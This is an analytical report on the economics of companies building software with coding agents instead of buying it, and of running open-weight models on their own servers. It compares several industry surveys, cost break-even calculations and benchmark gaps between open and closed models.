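The cost most likely to remain is paying people to take responsibility for changes to the software. Someone has to decide whether the company wants a change, check it, and answer for it if it breaks a law. For an internal dashboard, this might take a few hours a month, and agents could cut later costs by much more than half. A core banking system might need a permanent team however capable the agents are. This difference supports Klotz's division between types of software more than it supports the general rule.

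### Owning the code and renting the model

When a company builds with a coding agent, it owns the program but usually rents the model that writes and repairs it. Klotz argues that this turns in-house development into one of Williamson's hybrids. The company pays by the token, at prices someone else sets, for models that change every few months. The model developer may see its source code and business rules, which a supplier of ordinary programming tools would not. The same instructions can produce different code on different days, so the company needs people and tests to check the results.

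These are real differences, but "hybrid" may be the wrong word for them. Williamson meant long-term arrangements between parties that can't easily replace each other. A company that pays per token and can move to another developer next month is closer to making an ordinary market purchase. Klotz himself says that AI suppliers are easier to replace than business software, because the company keeps the code. The arrangement comes closer to a hybrid when a company signs a multi-year minimum commitment with a developer or builds its agents around one developer's tools.

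How much this dependence matters also varies with what the company has built. If an agent wrote a complaints tracker that contains no AI, the tracker keeps running when the developer withdraws the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. Repairs may have to wait or be done with another model. An assistant that sends every question to a rented model stops answering unless the company can switch it to a different one. Running an open-weight model on its own servers would protect the company from a sudden withdrawal and keep its code private, but Klotz objects that these models are less capable than the best commercial ones.

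A model developer's price increase can affect vendors as well as companies that build in-house, so it may do little to weaken the case for building. Suppose that $60 of the $100 in-house cost per user goes to a model developer, and the developer triples its price. The in-house cost rises to $220. If the vendor's price stays the same, the break-even volume rises from 500 users to about 588. But a vendor selling a similar assistant probably rents a model too. If it pays the same increase and adds $120 to its own price, buying also becomes $120 more expensive per user. The gap between p and c then doesn't change, and the break-even volume stays at 500.

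## What companies have built instead of bought

McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 nations online from May 4 to June 8, 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 32% of them said their organization had skipped a software purchase because it could build the same thing with coding agents. That is direct evidence that companies are building things they would once have bought, but vendors may have lost very little revenue even if the figure is exactly right.

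### What the 32% counts

McKinsey counted every respondent whose organization had decided against buying one or more additional products or features, so a company that skipped a $500 add-on would count the same as one that skipped 20 large programs.

If 100 companies each rented 100 programs at $50,000 a year, vendors would collect $500 million a year. If 32 of those companies each turned down one additional program, vendors would miss out on $1.6 million, or about 0.3% of that revenue. At 20 programs each, they would miss out on $32 million, or 6.4%. McKinsey's figure would be 32% in both cases.

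The question was about additional software, so a company could answer yes and still renew all its subscriptions. Forkast, a news site, wrote that 32% of organizations had "decided against buying off-the-shelf software", which sounds as if they had stopped buying it altogether.

McKinsey asked the question only of respondents whose organizations regularly use AI in at least one part of the business, nearly nine in ten of the sample. If none of the other organizations skipped a purchase for this reason, the share for the whole sample would be about 28%. The respondents also ranged from chief executives to junior staff, and someone in marketing may not know what the IT department has turned down.

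The share was highest in technology, at 41%, and lowest in insurance (19%) and the public and social sector (17%). Healthcare providers and payers came second at 39%, which is surprising for a heavily regulated industry. But only 47 people from that industry answered, so the margin of error is about 14 percentage points.

McKinsey also looked at "high performers", the 6% of respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of their organization's operating profit and describe its value as significant. Nearly half had skipped a software purchase, compared with 31% of other respondents. Building software may have helped these companies, or they may have better engineers, who would make both in-house software and AI more successful. High performers were also about three times as likely as others to say that costs had limited their use of coding agents.

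### Four surveys that seem to disagree

EY (2026) also reported in July that many senior leaders in the United States were developing custom software in-house, though token costs were making a majority of leaders reconsider their approach to AI. Other surveys show no such shift, or a shift in the opposite direction.

The Futurum Group's *Enterprises Maintain 56% Build-In-House Preference Despite SaaS Strengths* (2026) found that 56.0% of IT decision-makers preferred to build most applications themselves and buy only where necessary, compared with 56.6% in late 2025. (SaaS, software as a service, is software rented over the internet.) Wang and colleagues, by contrast, saw a continued shift toward buying AI applications in most areas of use. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures' report *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) found the largest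 change, with the share of AI solutions that companies built internally falling from 47% in 2024 to 24% a year later.

| Survey | What it asked about | What the result measures | Who answered | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026 | Skipping additional software because coding agents could build it | Respondents reporting at least one such decision: 32% | 1,719 people in 97 nations, though only those at AI-using organizations got this question | McKinsey advises companies on AI and has invested in OpenAI's deployment business |
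| The Futurum Group, chart dated January 2026 | Building or buying applications of all kinds | Decision-makers who prefer to build most of them: 56.0% | 830 IT decision-makers worldwide | Sells research and marketing services, including help with selling software |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | Building on AI models or buying AI applications | Direction of change in each area of use | 100 executives at very large companies | Andreessen Horowitz owns part of OpenAI and backs software startups |
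| Tully and colleagues, November 2025 | Building or buying AI | Share of AI solutions or use cases built internally: 24% | 495 US decision-makers at companies using AI | Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic and in AI application startups |

Much of the disagreement arises because the surveys cover different software. Menlo and Andreessen Horowitz asked about AI products, while McKinsey asked about any software that a coding agent could write. A company that uses Claude Code to write its own complaints tracker would count as a buyer in Menlo's survey, because it bought Claude Code, and as having skipped a purchase in McKinsey's, because it didn't buy a tracker. Such cases are probably common, since Menlo estimates that spending on AI coding tools rose from $550 million in 2024 to $4 billion in 2025, making them the largest category of AI application.

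Menlo's figure is also a share, so it can fall even as the number of in-house builds grows. If companies had 100 AI use cases in 2024 and 200 in 2025, they would have built 47 in-house in 2024 and 48 in 2025. Menlo doesn't give the number of use cases, but it estimates that spending on generative AI more than tripled. It also says that companies kept investing heavily in internal builds, while ready-made products reached production faster. Some builds that were unfinished in November 2025 may have gone into use since.

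Futurum measured what people prefer, and an IT director who would rather build may still buy because the engineers are busy. "Build" may also refer to small projects. At 53.3% of the organizations in Futurum's survey, between 20% and 40% of employees outside IT created or changed applications with tools that require little or no programming. Many of these tools come from software vendors. For example, a company whose salesperson builds an approval form in Power Apps still pays Microsoft for the tool.

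One company could therefore fit all four results. Its IT director might prefer to build, while the company bought three of its four AI products, replaced the AI assistant it had built for staff with a packaged one, and recently had an agent write a small program instead of subscribing to one.

Futurum's result fits less well with the idea that coding agents had already changed companies' minds by early 2026. With 830 respondents, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, so a large shift should have been visible. But the chart is dated January, four months before McKinsey began its survey, and coding agents improved a lot in that time.

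The two surveys that found more buying both come from investors in companies that sell AI applications. Each investor also ranks one of its own investments first among model developers. Menlo estimated that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on models through APIs in 2025 and OpenAI 27%, while Andreessen Horowitz put OpenAI's share at about 56%. Part of the difference comes from the samples, because Menlo included startups' use and Andreessen Horowitz left out coding startups, which spend heavily on Claude. Still, the pattern is a reason for caution about the size of any result that suits the sponsor.

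Spending is somewhat better evidence than a stated preference. Executives in the Andreessen Horowitz survey expected their companies to spend an average of about $3.9 million on AI applications, but the companies spent an average of nearly $6 million. This supports the claim that companies were buying more AI products, though they may also have been building more.

Established vendors may not have received most of that money. Menlo estimates that startups took 63% of revenue from AI applications in 2025, up from 36% a year earlier, although 65% of the executives in the other survey said they preferred an established vendor. Menlo's estimate leaves out AI features inside existing software, such as the assistant in Intuit's accounting programs, and established vendors often sell AI this way. Its list of leading office assistants also includes ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude for Work, so the startup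 share probably includes two very large companies.

### Whether outside partners succeed twice as often

Critics of in-house development often cite a finding from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) that projects with outside partners succeed about twice as often as internal builds. The report comes from NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops ways for AI agents to work together. It draws on interviews with people at 52 organizations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four conferences and a review of more than 300 public AI projects, all conducted in the first half of 2025. In the interview sample, outside partnerships reached deployment about 67% of the time and internal builds about 33%.

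According to the same report, 20% of organizations had tried a custom or task-specific AI tool and 5% had put one into production, so a quarter of those that ran a trial succeeded. But if partnerships succeeded 67% of the time and builds 33%, the overall rate should be between those figures, not below both.

The most likely explanation is that the report uses several definitions of success. A tool counted toward the 5% only if users or executives judged that it had caused a "marked and sustained" improvement in productivity or profit. The appendix defines success as deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable targets. The 67% and 33% refer to projects that "reached deployment", which could be an easier test. A table labels almost the same numbers as percentages of deployments, which would make them shares of a total rather than success rates.

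That last difference greatly affects the comparison. Suppose 30 projects reached deployment, 20 from partnerships and 10 from internal builds. If companies had started 30 of each, partnerships would have succeeded twice as often. If they had started 30 partnerships and 60 builds, partnerships would have succeeded four times as often. The report says that builds were much more common but gives no totals, so the real gap could be larger than the widely cited twofold one.

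The categories also favor partnerships. The 67% covers outside partnerships "with learning-capable, customized tools", so the report compares a promising kind of outside product with internal builds of every kind. Its "Buy" category includes tools that the customer develops jointly with a vendor, while its "Hybrid" category covers tools that an internal team develops jointly with a vendor. These descriptions are so similar that some projects could have gone into either, and the report says it has too little data to give a figure for "Hybrid".

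Companies may also build the hardest projects themselves because no vendor sells what they need. A vendor trial often starts only after weeks of meetings and legal review, while an engineer can start an internal one in an afternoon, so more weak ideas reach an internal trial. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, warning that companies that choose partnerships may differ in technical ability and willingness to take risks, and that the correlation doesn't prove partnerships caused the better results.

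Even if the gap was measured accurately, it could be partly due to chance because the sample is small. If the 52 interviews had covered one project each, split evenly between the two types, the difference of about 33 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 26 points.

Most of the published criticism concerns the report's more famous claim, that 95% of organizations got no return from generative AI. Werbach (2025) objected in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* that the report gives no details about the organizations or the survey and no support for the 95%. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) made the same complaint. Rob Wiblin of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours pointed out that 80% of the organizations had never tried a custom tool, so they could not have failed with one. He also found that all four authors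 were developing or selling AI agent systems. The report doesn't disclose this interest, though it concludes that companies need such systems, should get them from outside, and might consider NANDA's.

Press coverage overstated the report's finding on internal builds. Fortune (2025), which first brought the report wide attention, wrote that internal builds succeed "only one-third as often" as purchases. In the report's own figures, they succeed about half as often.

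An approach with a higher success rate can also cost more per success. If an internal trial costs $50,000 and one in three succeeds, the company spends an average of $150,000 for each success. If a partnership costs $200,000 and two in three succeed, it spends $300,000. The partnership would be the better choice only if it saved enough time or produced a much better tool.

Outside partners quite plausibly did better in early 2025, since a good vendor has already learned from its mistakes with other customers. Menlo's survey found a lower success rate for purchases, with 47% of AI deals reaching production once a company had committed to exploring a product. But the projects in the NANDA report mostly used models from 2024 or early 2025, so they can't show how well a company can build with late-2026 agents.

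### Building with the vendor's engineers

Model developers and cloud providers have put a lot of money into projects in which their "forward-deployed engineers" work inside a customer's organization and build AI systems with its staff. These projects are neither ordinary purchases nor in-house builds.

In May, OpenAI set up a separate business, the OpenAI Deployment Company, with more than $4 billion of initial investment (OpenAI, 2026). It started by agreeing to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and other specialists. By July, a second acquisition, of Northslope, was set to bring the total to hundreds (Axios, 2026). Anthropic had announced a similar firm a week before OpenAI, with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, and with about $1.5 billion in funding (Fortune, 2026). Amazon has its own version, with AWS putting $1 billion into forward-deployed AI engineers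 (Constantin, 2026). The practice had grown quickly by October, with AWS and Anthropic deploying thousands of specialized engineers (Hale, 2026).

If a bank hires OpenAI's team to speed up its handling of disputed card payments, the engineers first study where AI could save the most work and agree with the bank's managers on a few processes. They then design, test and install the system inside the bank, connecting OpenAI's models to the bank's payment records, access controls and approval rules. The bank gets a program that fits its own procedures, as it would from an in-house build, but OpenAI's employees may hold much of the knowledge of how it works.

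Surveys can easily miscount joint projects. If a company has 60 purchased AI tools, 20 internal builds and 20 joint projects, it built either 20% or 40% of its AI, depending on whether the joint projects count as built.

The bank also risks depending on an outsider who has learned its unusual systems, a problem Oliver Williamson described. It can reduce that risk by owning the code and involving its own engineers from the start. Switching to another model may still be difficult, because OpenAI advertises that its engineers can build for capabilities its future models will have. Amazon's engineers have less reason to care which model the customer uses, as long as it runs on AWS.

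This helps the newer firms get some of what Microsoft already has. The OpenAI Deployment Company's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. A private equity firm that owns a manufacturer can introduce OpenAI's engineers to its managers, which may help as much as a long relationship with a software vendor. McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company have also invested, although they might lose consulting work to these engineers.

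The number of engineers limits how many companies can get custom systems. If Tomoro's 150 people worked in teams of five, they could serve 30 customers at a time, while OpenAI says more than a million businesses use its products. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) says its venture will serve mid-sized companies, which often lack in-house engineers, but each custom system still takes skilled people to build and support.

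Employees can also build on a vendor's product without engineers. According to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), the Spanish bank BBVA regularly uses more than 4,000 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that staff have set up with instructions and documents for a particular job. Each one may save BBVA from buying a small application, but they all run on ChatGPT, so each one also makes the bank more dependent on OpenAI. BBVA isn't an ordinary customer, since it is also a founding partner of the OpenAI Deployment Company.

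### Two companies that dropped a vendor

Klarna, the Swedish payments company, is probably the best-known example of a company replacing purchased software. In August 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had stopped using Salesforce and would soon drop Workday. Many people concluded that AI had replaced both.

Siemiatkowski corrected this account in March 2025. He explained that Klarna had moved information scattered across many rented programs into a database it controlled, then used AI to help build its own tools around it. These tools, not a language model, had partly replaced its customer software. For staff records, Klarna had switched to Deel, another software vendor. He doubted that most companies would do the same and thought it more likely that a few software firms would take over the work of many.

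A smaller case shows how cheap the first version can be. In December 2025 Lee Robinson of Cursor, the coding-tool company, described moving its website off Sanity, a rented system for editing and publishing content. He had expected the job to take weeks, but with coding agents it took three days and about $260 in tokens. Sanity replied that Cursor still needed a way to manage its content and would now have to maintain that system itself. Both companies had a commercial interest in their arguments, since Cursor sells coding agents and Sanity sells content software.

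The $260 spent on tokens for the move is a poor guide to the cost over several years. If an engineer spends two hours a month maintaining the new system at $100 an hour, upkeep costs $2,400 a year, about nine times as much. That could still be a bargain for Cursor, whose staff are comfortable editing code, but a retailer whose marketing team needs an engineer to change a headline would probably regret making the same move.

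If agents maintain the software, companies also keep paying for tokens after the first version is built. In McKinsey's survey, one in five respondents said that AI operating costs had limited their organization's use of AI, and about one in ten said this of coding agents in particular. Michael Chui, a co-author of the survey, notes that companies' token use has grown faster than the price per token has fallen.

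### More code, but far fewer extra releases

If coding agents were letting companies replace a lot of software, developers who use them should be finishing many more programs. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested this with more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code. The study combined public records with Microsoft's internal data on which AI tools the developers used and when.

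Developers who adopt AI may be busier than others anyway, so the economists matched each of them with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Using an earlier year helped keep people already using AI privately out of the comparison group. The two groups followed similar trends before the adoption date.

The effect shrank at each stage between writing code and releasing a product. The figures below combine three generations of tools: code completion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

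| What developers produced | Increase after adopting all three generations |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues explain this by the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows how strong this effect is. If C is the amount of code, H the amount of human work and Y the finished output, then

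Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If C and H both start at 1, so does Y. Raising C to 2.8, to match the increase in commits, raises Y by only 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by 26%. But if C rose to 2.8 and people also did 50% more reviewing and planning, output would rise by about 80%. A company that wants more finished software would therefore gain more from speeding up its reviews than from generating more code.

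The economists also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose after mid-2025, sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase on any of the four. The extra apps may be low quality, or people may need more time to find them.

These results apply only loosely to companies replacing purchased software, because the study doesn't cover enterprise software or programs that companies use only internally. A complaints tracker for 20 employees doesn't have to attract users in an app store, and the company may accept rougher work than it would sell to customers. An employee in the complaints department who has never used GitHub could also build it. The gains for such programs could well be larger than 30%. But engineers who save nearly three times as many changes won't necessarily replace three times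 as many vendors.

### Software vendors' revenue since the sell-off

Investors acted as though companies would quickly replace purchased software. Software shares fell in early 2026, especially heavily after Anthropic released plugins at the end of January that let Claude do legal, sales and financial work. Investors also feared companies would need fewer licenses because agents would do the work of some employees, so a fall in vendors' revenue wouldn't necessarily mean customers were building their own software.

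Salesforce's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was roughly 13% higher than a year earlier. About four percentage points of that probably came from buying Informatica, a data-management company, in November 2025. The remaining growth of about 9% is close to what Salesforce reported for the same quarter of 2025, before the sell-off. Revenue from Microsoft's office software has also kept growing.

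A vendor's revenue can grow even as some customers leave, if it charges the others more. Salesforce raised the prices of its main products by an average of about 6% in August 2025. Its shares fell sharply in December 2026, when its forecast disappointed investors despite a strong quarter.

Contracts also delay the effect. If a vendor's customers all sign for three years, only about 28% of the contracts come up for renewal in ten months. Even if one in ten of those customers left to build their own software, the vendor would lose less than 3% of its revenue, which growth of 9% could easily hide. Renewal rates would show the change sooner. Before the sell-off, Salesforce was losing about 8% of its business a year through cancellations and reductions, so a clear rise above that would be an early sign of trouble. Some of the departing customers would be moving to another vendor, though, as Klarna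 did with its staff records.

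## Companies that run their own models

A company that builds its own software with a coding agent usually still rents the model behind it. Some companies also run the model themselves, which gives them more control. But they take on hardware and specialist work that a model developer would otherwise handle, and they save money only with heavy use.

### Four options and who controls what

The bank with the staff assistant could stop depending on GPT or Claude in four ways.

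The most expensive way for a company to get its own model is to train one from scratch. Engineers collect hundreds of billions of words, remove duplicates and junk, choose the model's size and design, and train it for weeks on hundreds or thousands of chips. After this, the model can only continue a piece of text, so they train it again on examples of instructions and good answers. Once they have tested it, the company still needs servers to run it.

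Bloomberg, the financial data company, was early to build its own model. *BloombergGPT* (Wu et al., 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters, trained on roughly equal amounts of financial documents and general text. The final training run used 512 Nvidia chips for about 53 days, or roughly 650,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, the chips alone would cost $2.6 million. The model beat open models of similar size on financial tasks.

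GPT-4, a general model, did better than BloombergGPT on many financial tasks. Li and colleagues (2023), at Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan, compared the two models' results on several of the same tests. On questions that require calculations from a company's financial report, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people and companies. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two weeks before Bloomberg published its paper, so BloombergGPT was already behind on many financial tasks when the paper came out.

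OpenAI could spend far more on computing, so the result doesn't show that the financial data was useless. But few companies can match OpenAI's spending. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the most advanced systems increasingly come from a small number of organizations.

Further training of an open-weight model is much cheaper. The bank downloads a model, collects examples of the work it wants done, trains the model on them, and compares the result with the original on questions neither was trained on. The chips may cost only a few thousand dollars, so the examples are often the larger expense. For instance, 3,000 examples cost $45,000 if an expert paid $90 an hour spends ten minutes on each. This method suits a repeated judgment, such as sorting complaints into the bank's own categories. It is a poor way to teach the model the policy manuals, because the bank would have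 to retrain it whenever a policy changed.

The bank could also run an open-weight model unchanged on its own machines. It would not need the examples, but its engineers would still have to install the software that serves the model, connect it to the bank's sign-in system, fix failures and keep spare capacity for busy hours.

Finally, the bank could pay a cloud provider, or a specialist host such as Together AI or Fireworks, to run an open-weight model for it. It would pay by the token, as it does for GPT.

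| Option | Who controls the data | Who controls the parameters | Who controls the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | The bank, though a cloud provider stores the data if the bank rents chips | The bank | Usually a cloud provider |
| Further training of an open-weight model | The bank, and any partner that does the training | The bank, within the original license | The bank or a host |
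| Open-weight model unchanged on own machines | The bank | The bank has a copy to keep, within the license | The bank |
| Open-weight model at a cloud provider | The bank, but its prompts pass through the provider's servers | The provider runs one copy, and the bank can download another | The provider |

The bank can use an open-weight model without sending any data to the model's developer, even if that developer is Chinese. For example, Moonshot, the Chinese firm that makes Kimi, receives the bank's prompts if the bank uses Moonshot's own service, but not if the bank runs Kimi on its own servers or through an American host.

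The bank still can't find out exactly what data such a model was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the formal definition of open source requires.

### When owned servers cost less

Suppose the bank's own servers and the staff who run them cost $3 million a year, and each million tokens adds 50 cents, mostly for electricity. A rented closed model costs $5 per million tokens, so the bank saves $4.50 on each million it processes itself. By the same break-even formula as for building software, with tokens in place of users, the bank would need to process about 667 billion tokens a year to recover the $3 million. Its assistant uses 220 million tokens a day, or only about 80 billion a year.

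Servers also have limited capacity. If the bank's servers can process at most a trillion tokens a year, the bank has to use about two-thirds of that capacity to break even.

| Tokens a year | Capacity used | Own servers | Rented closed model at $5 | Hosted open-weight model at $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 8% | $3.04 million | $0.40 million | $0.08 million |
| 500 billion | 50% | $3.25 million | $2.50 million | $0.50 million |
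| 667 billion | 67% | $3.33 million | $3.33 million | $0.67 million |
| 1 trillion | 100% | $3.50 million | $5.00 million | $1.00 million |

Two-thirds of capacity is hard to reach with a staff assistant, because employees ask questions during perhaps 50 of the 168 hours in a week and the bank has to buy enough servers for the busiest of those hours. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found that 81% of enterprises running AI in production said the AI chips they use were idle at least half the time. These are respondents' estimates and may include rented chips. With the numbers above, a company that used half of its servers' capacity would pay $750,000 a year more than if it rented.

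The bank could fill the quiet hours with work that can wait, such as classifying old documents overnight. If that added 300 billion tokens to a daytime load of 500 billion, its own servers would cost $3.4 million and renting would cost $4 million. But the difference is a saving only if the bank would have paid a model developer to classify those documents anyway.

A cheap hosted open-weight model changes the result much more. If it costs $1 per million tokens, the bank saves only 50 cents per million by using its own servers, so the threshold rises to 6 trillion tokens a year. That is six times what the servers can process, and buying more would raise the fixed cost. Even at full load, the bank's own servers cost $3.50 per million tokens. The host can charge less because requests from many customers keep its machines busy day and night.

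Actual average prices are lower than the invented ones. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese account of Menlo Ventures' 2026 report, gives averages of about $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed ones. At $0.70, the threshold would be 15 trillion tokens a year. At $0.13, the bank would pay more for electricity than for the hosted model.

The right price for the bank depends on its mix of tokens. Agents repeatedly send the same files to a model, and hosts charge much less for text they have recently processed. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), a new input token costs nearly eight times as much as a repeated one on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many firms, and an output token costs 28 times as much. An assistant that answers thousands of different questions will probably cost more per token than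 the average.

Providers can also raise prices. Mozilla notes that in August DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. A customer that depends on a closed model has to pay such an increase or rewrite its prompts for another model, while one using open weights can look for another host that runs the same model.

Some companies will buy servers anyway, because their rules forbid sending certain data outside the company or because a factory can't rely on its internet connection. With these numbers, a company that uses 500 billion tokens a year would pay $2.75 million more to run its own servers than to have a host run an open-weight model.

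### How far open-weight models trail

The cost comparison assumes that the open-weight model is good enough for the work. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka measured the gap between open-weight and closed models on December 3, 2026, using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each leading open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

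| Model | Score | How long ago a closed model reached that score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 337 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 323 | 177 days |

The lag depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and its lag grew by a day each day after that. A company that won't use Chinese models has to accept a lag of about six months.

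Other measures give larger gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Barry found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months when the questions were public but eight to ten months when they were private. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. A bank's own work is more like a private test, so the lag is probably longer than 93 days for many companies.

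The best open-weight models are also too big for modest hardware. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, storing them takes 14 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece, and processing text takes further memory. Mozilla found that the best model that runs on one server scored 10 points below the leader on another Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Benchmark scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore don't show what a company would get for the price of running a small model on its own server.

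Firms that sell open-weight models or services around them have been more hopeful. Jamie Dborin founded Doubleword, which sells ways to run such models. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, he used past changes in the lag to predict that an open model would reach the frontier on that date. Raschka happened to take his measurement on the same day and found a gap of three months. Another company founder, Messer (2026), wrote in October in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* that the gap had "nearly closed". Open-weight models keep catching up with particular closed models, but by then the closed developers have usually released something better.

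For many jobs, a lag of three months, or even ten, doesn't matter. Models could answer questions from policy manuals well before 2026. The lag matters much more for difficult programming or long agent tasks, where last winter's models often failed.

### How much businesses use them

Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* puts open-weight models at 19% of business use in the fall of 2026, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. According to 观察者网, the report draws mainly on a September survey of 400 American decision-makers.

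Three firms that pass customers' requests on to models have published figures on their customers' use of open-weight models. Blake (2026) reports in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* that these models' share of tokens at the data company Databricks rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) adds that the Databricks figures come from more than 10,000 organizations. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* that the share was higher at OpenRouter and at Vercel, which sells tools to web developers.

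| Source and date | Open-weight share of use | Open-weight share of spending | Source's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, September | 19% | 4% | Invests in Anthropic |
| Blake, on Databricks in November | 30.9% | Not given | Databricks hosts open-weight models |
| Vaughan-Nichols, on Vercel in August | 56% | 14% | Vercel sells access to many models |
| OpenRouter, late November | 78% | Just over 25% | Sells access to many models |

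OpenRouter and Vercel attract developers who like to compare models and prices, and agents send about four-fifths of OpenRouter's tokens. Databricks counts only tokens sent to models it hosts. It excludes tokens that a company sends through the same gateway to Claude using its own Anthropic account, which makes the open-weight share look larger. Menlo's 19% is probably the best guide to business as a whole, although Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and has an interest in a low figure.

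Price explains nearly all of the difference between open-weight models' 19% share of tokens and their 4% share of spending in Menlo's figures. If open-weight tokens cost $0.13 per million and the rest cost $0.70, a 19% share of tokens accounts for 4.2% of spending. Anthropic's models show the opposite pattern at Vercel, where they handled 32% of tokens in June but accounted for 61% of spending, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. The open-weight share of spending at Vercel stayed under 4% through June, then rose to nearly 9% in July and 14% in August.

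Menlo had also put the open share at 19% in late 2024, before it fell to 13% by the middle of 2025, according to figures covered by BigDATAwire. Open-weight models therefore seem to have regained lost share rather than made a breakthrough, though the market is now far larger. Menlo may not have measured use in quite the same way each time.

A bank that runs Llama on its own servers would not appear in any of the three gateways' counts, because its tokens never pass through an outside gateway. Surveys could in principle find such companies, but 27% of the enterprises that answered VentureBeat's question could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

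### Fine-tuning since January

In January 2026, Wang and colleagues found that large companies had moved away from fine-tuning. More than a third of the 100 executives in the study preferred closed models, citing how quickly these improved, a shortage of in-house AI specialists and, more surprisingly, data security. They also said the total costs of open and closed models were converging. Startups, by contrast, often used fine-tuned open models.

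Interest in open-weight models has grown since then, mainly for reasons of cost and control:

- Fortune (2026) reports data from the payments company Ramp, which found that 6.1% of businesses buying AI paid for platforms that serve open models in July, up from 4.5% in January.
- In August, Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found several executives testing them but called them "far from the norm". An engineer at the consultancy PwC said it was one of the three subjects clients raised most, though he did not yet see use at scale.
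- A UBS survey from the same month, which 华尔街见闻's *瑞银企业调研* (2026) summarizes in Chinese, found that the large, mostly non-technology companies it covered still relied mainly on GPT and Claude.
- In November, 58% of 259 executives told Capgemini that they expected to use more open-weight models, according to EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026). Capgemini is a consultancy that can earn fees from such projects.

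These findings are consistent with the one from January, because a company can send more work to a hosted open-weight model without training anything. Fine-tuning has grown from a low base. 观察者网 reports Menlo's figures that 6% of AI developers did post-training, which includes fine-tuning, in 2025 and 10% did in 2026. Of the 2026 group, 91% relied on outside partners, so only about 1% of all developers did post-training without help.

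Companies may also hesitate because models go out of date quickly. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that models on Vercel have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. A bank that spends two months adapting a model may find that a newer one does better without adaptation. The bank can reuse its examples and tests, but it has to repeat the training and checking.

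The sellers emphasize control of data. At a July conference, Vipul Ved Prakash of Together AI argued that companies were reconsidering whether to give proprietary data to closed models (SiliconANGLE, *Open-weight AI models drive shift to data control*, 2026). Together AI hosts open models, so its customers still send their data to an outside company.

The economist Christian Catalini makes a better case for control in a September column for South Korea's Herald Business. He recalls that in 2017 Walmart told some of its technology suppliers not to run their work for it on AWS. Walmart was worried that its spending would strengthen Amazon, its main competitor, not that the service was poor. Model developers now sell finished products for finance, law and medicine, so some of their customers may come to see them as competitors too. Catalini points out that zero data retention doesn't remove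 this risk, because a developer that stores no customer data can still raise prices, withdraw a model or enter the customer's market.

He expects most corporate AI spending to end up in specialized systems that companies build from open weights and their own data, but little of the spending so far fits that forecast. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, predicts more narrowly that they will take a growing share of repetitive automated tasks (Interconnects, *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, 2026). The low prices and high token counts already point that way.

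Developers who try open models also find them harder to put into use. In Mozilla's survey, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure or computing (27%), followed by security and compliance, maintenance, and deployment. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, so its report of these problems is more believable.

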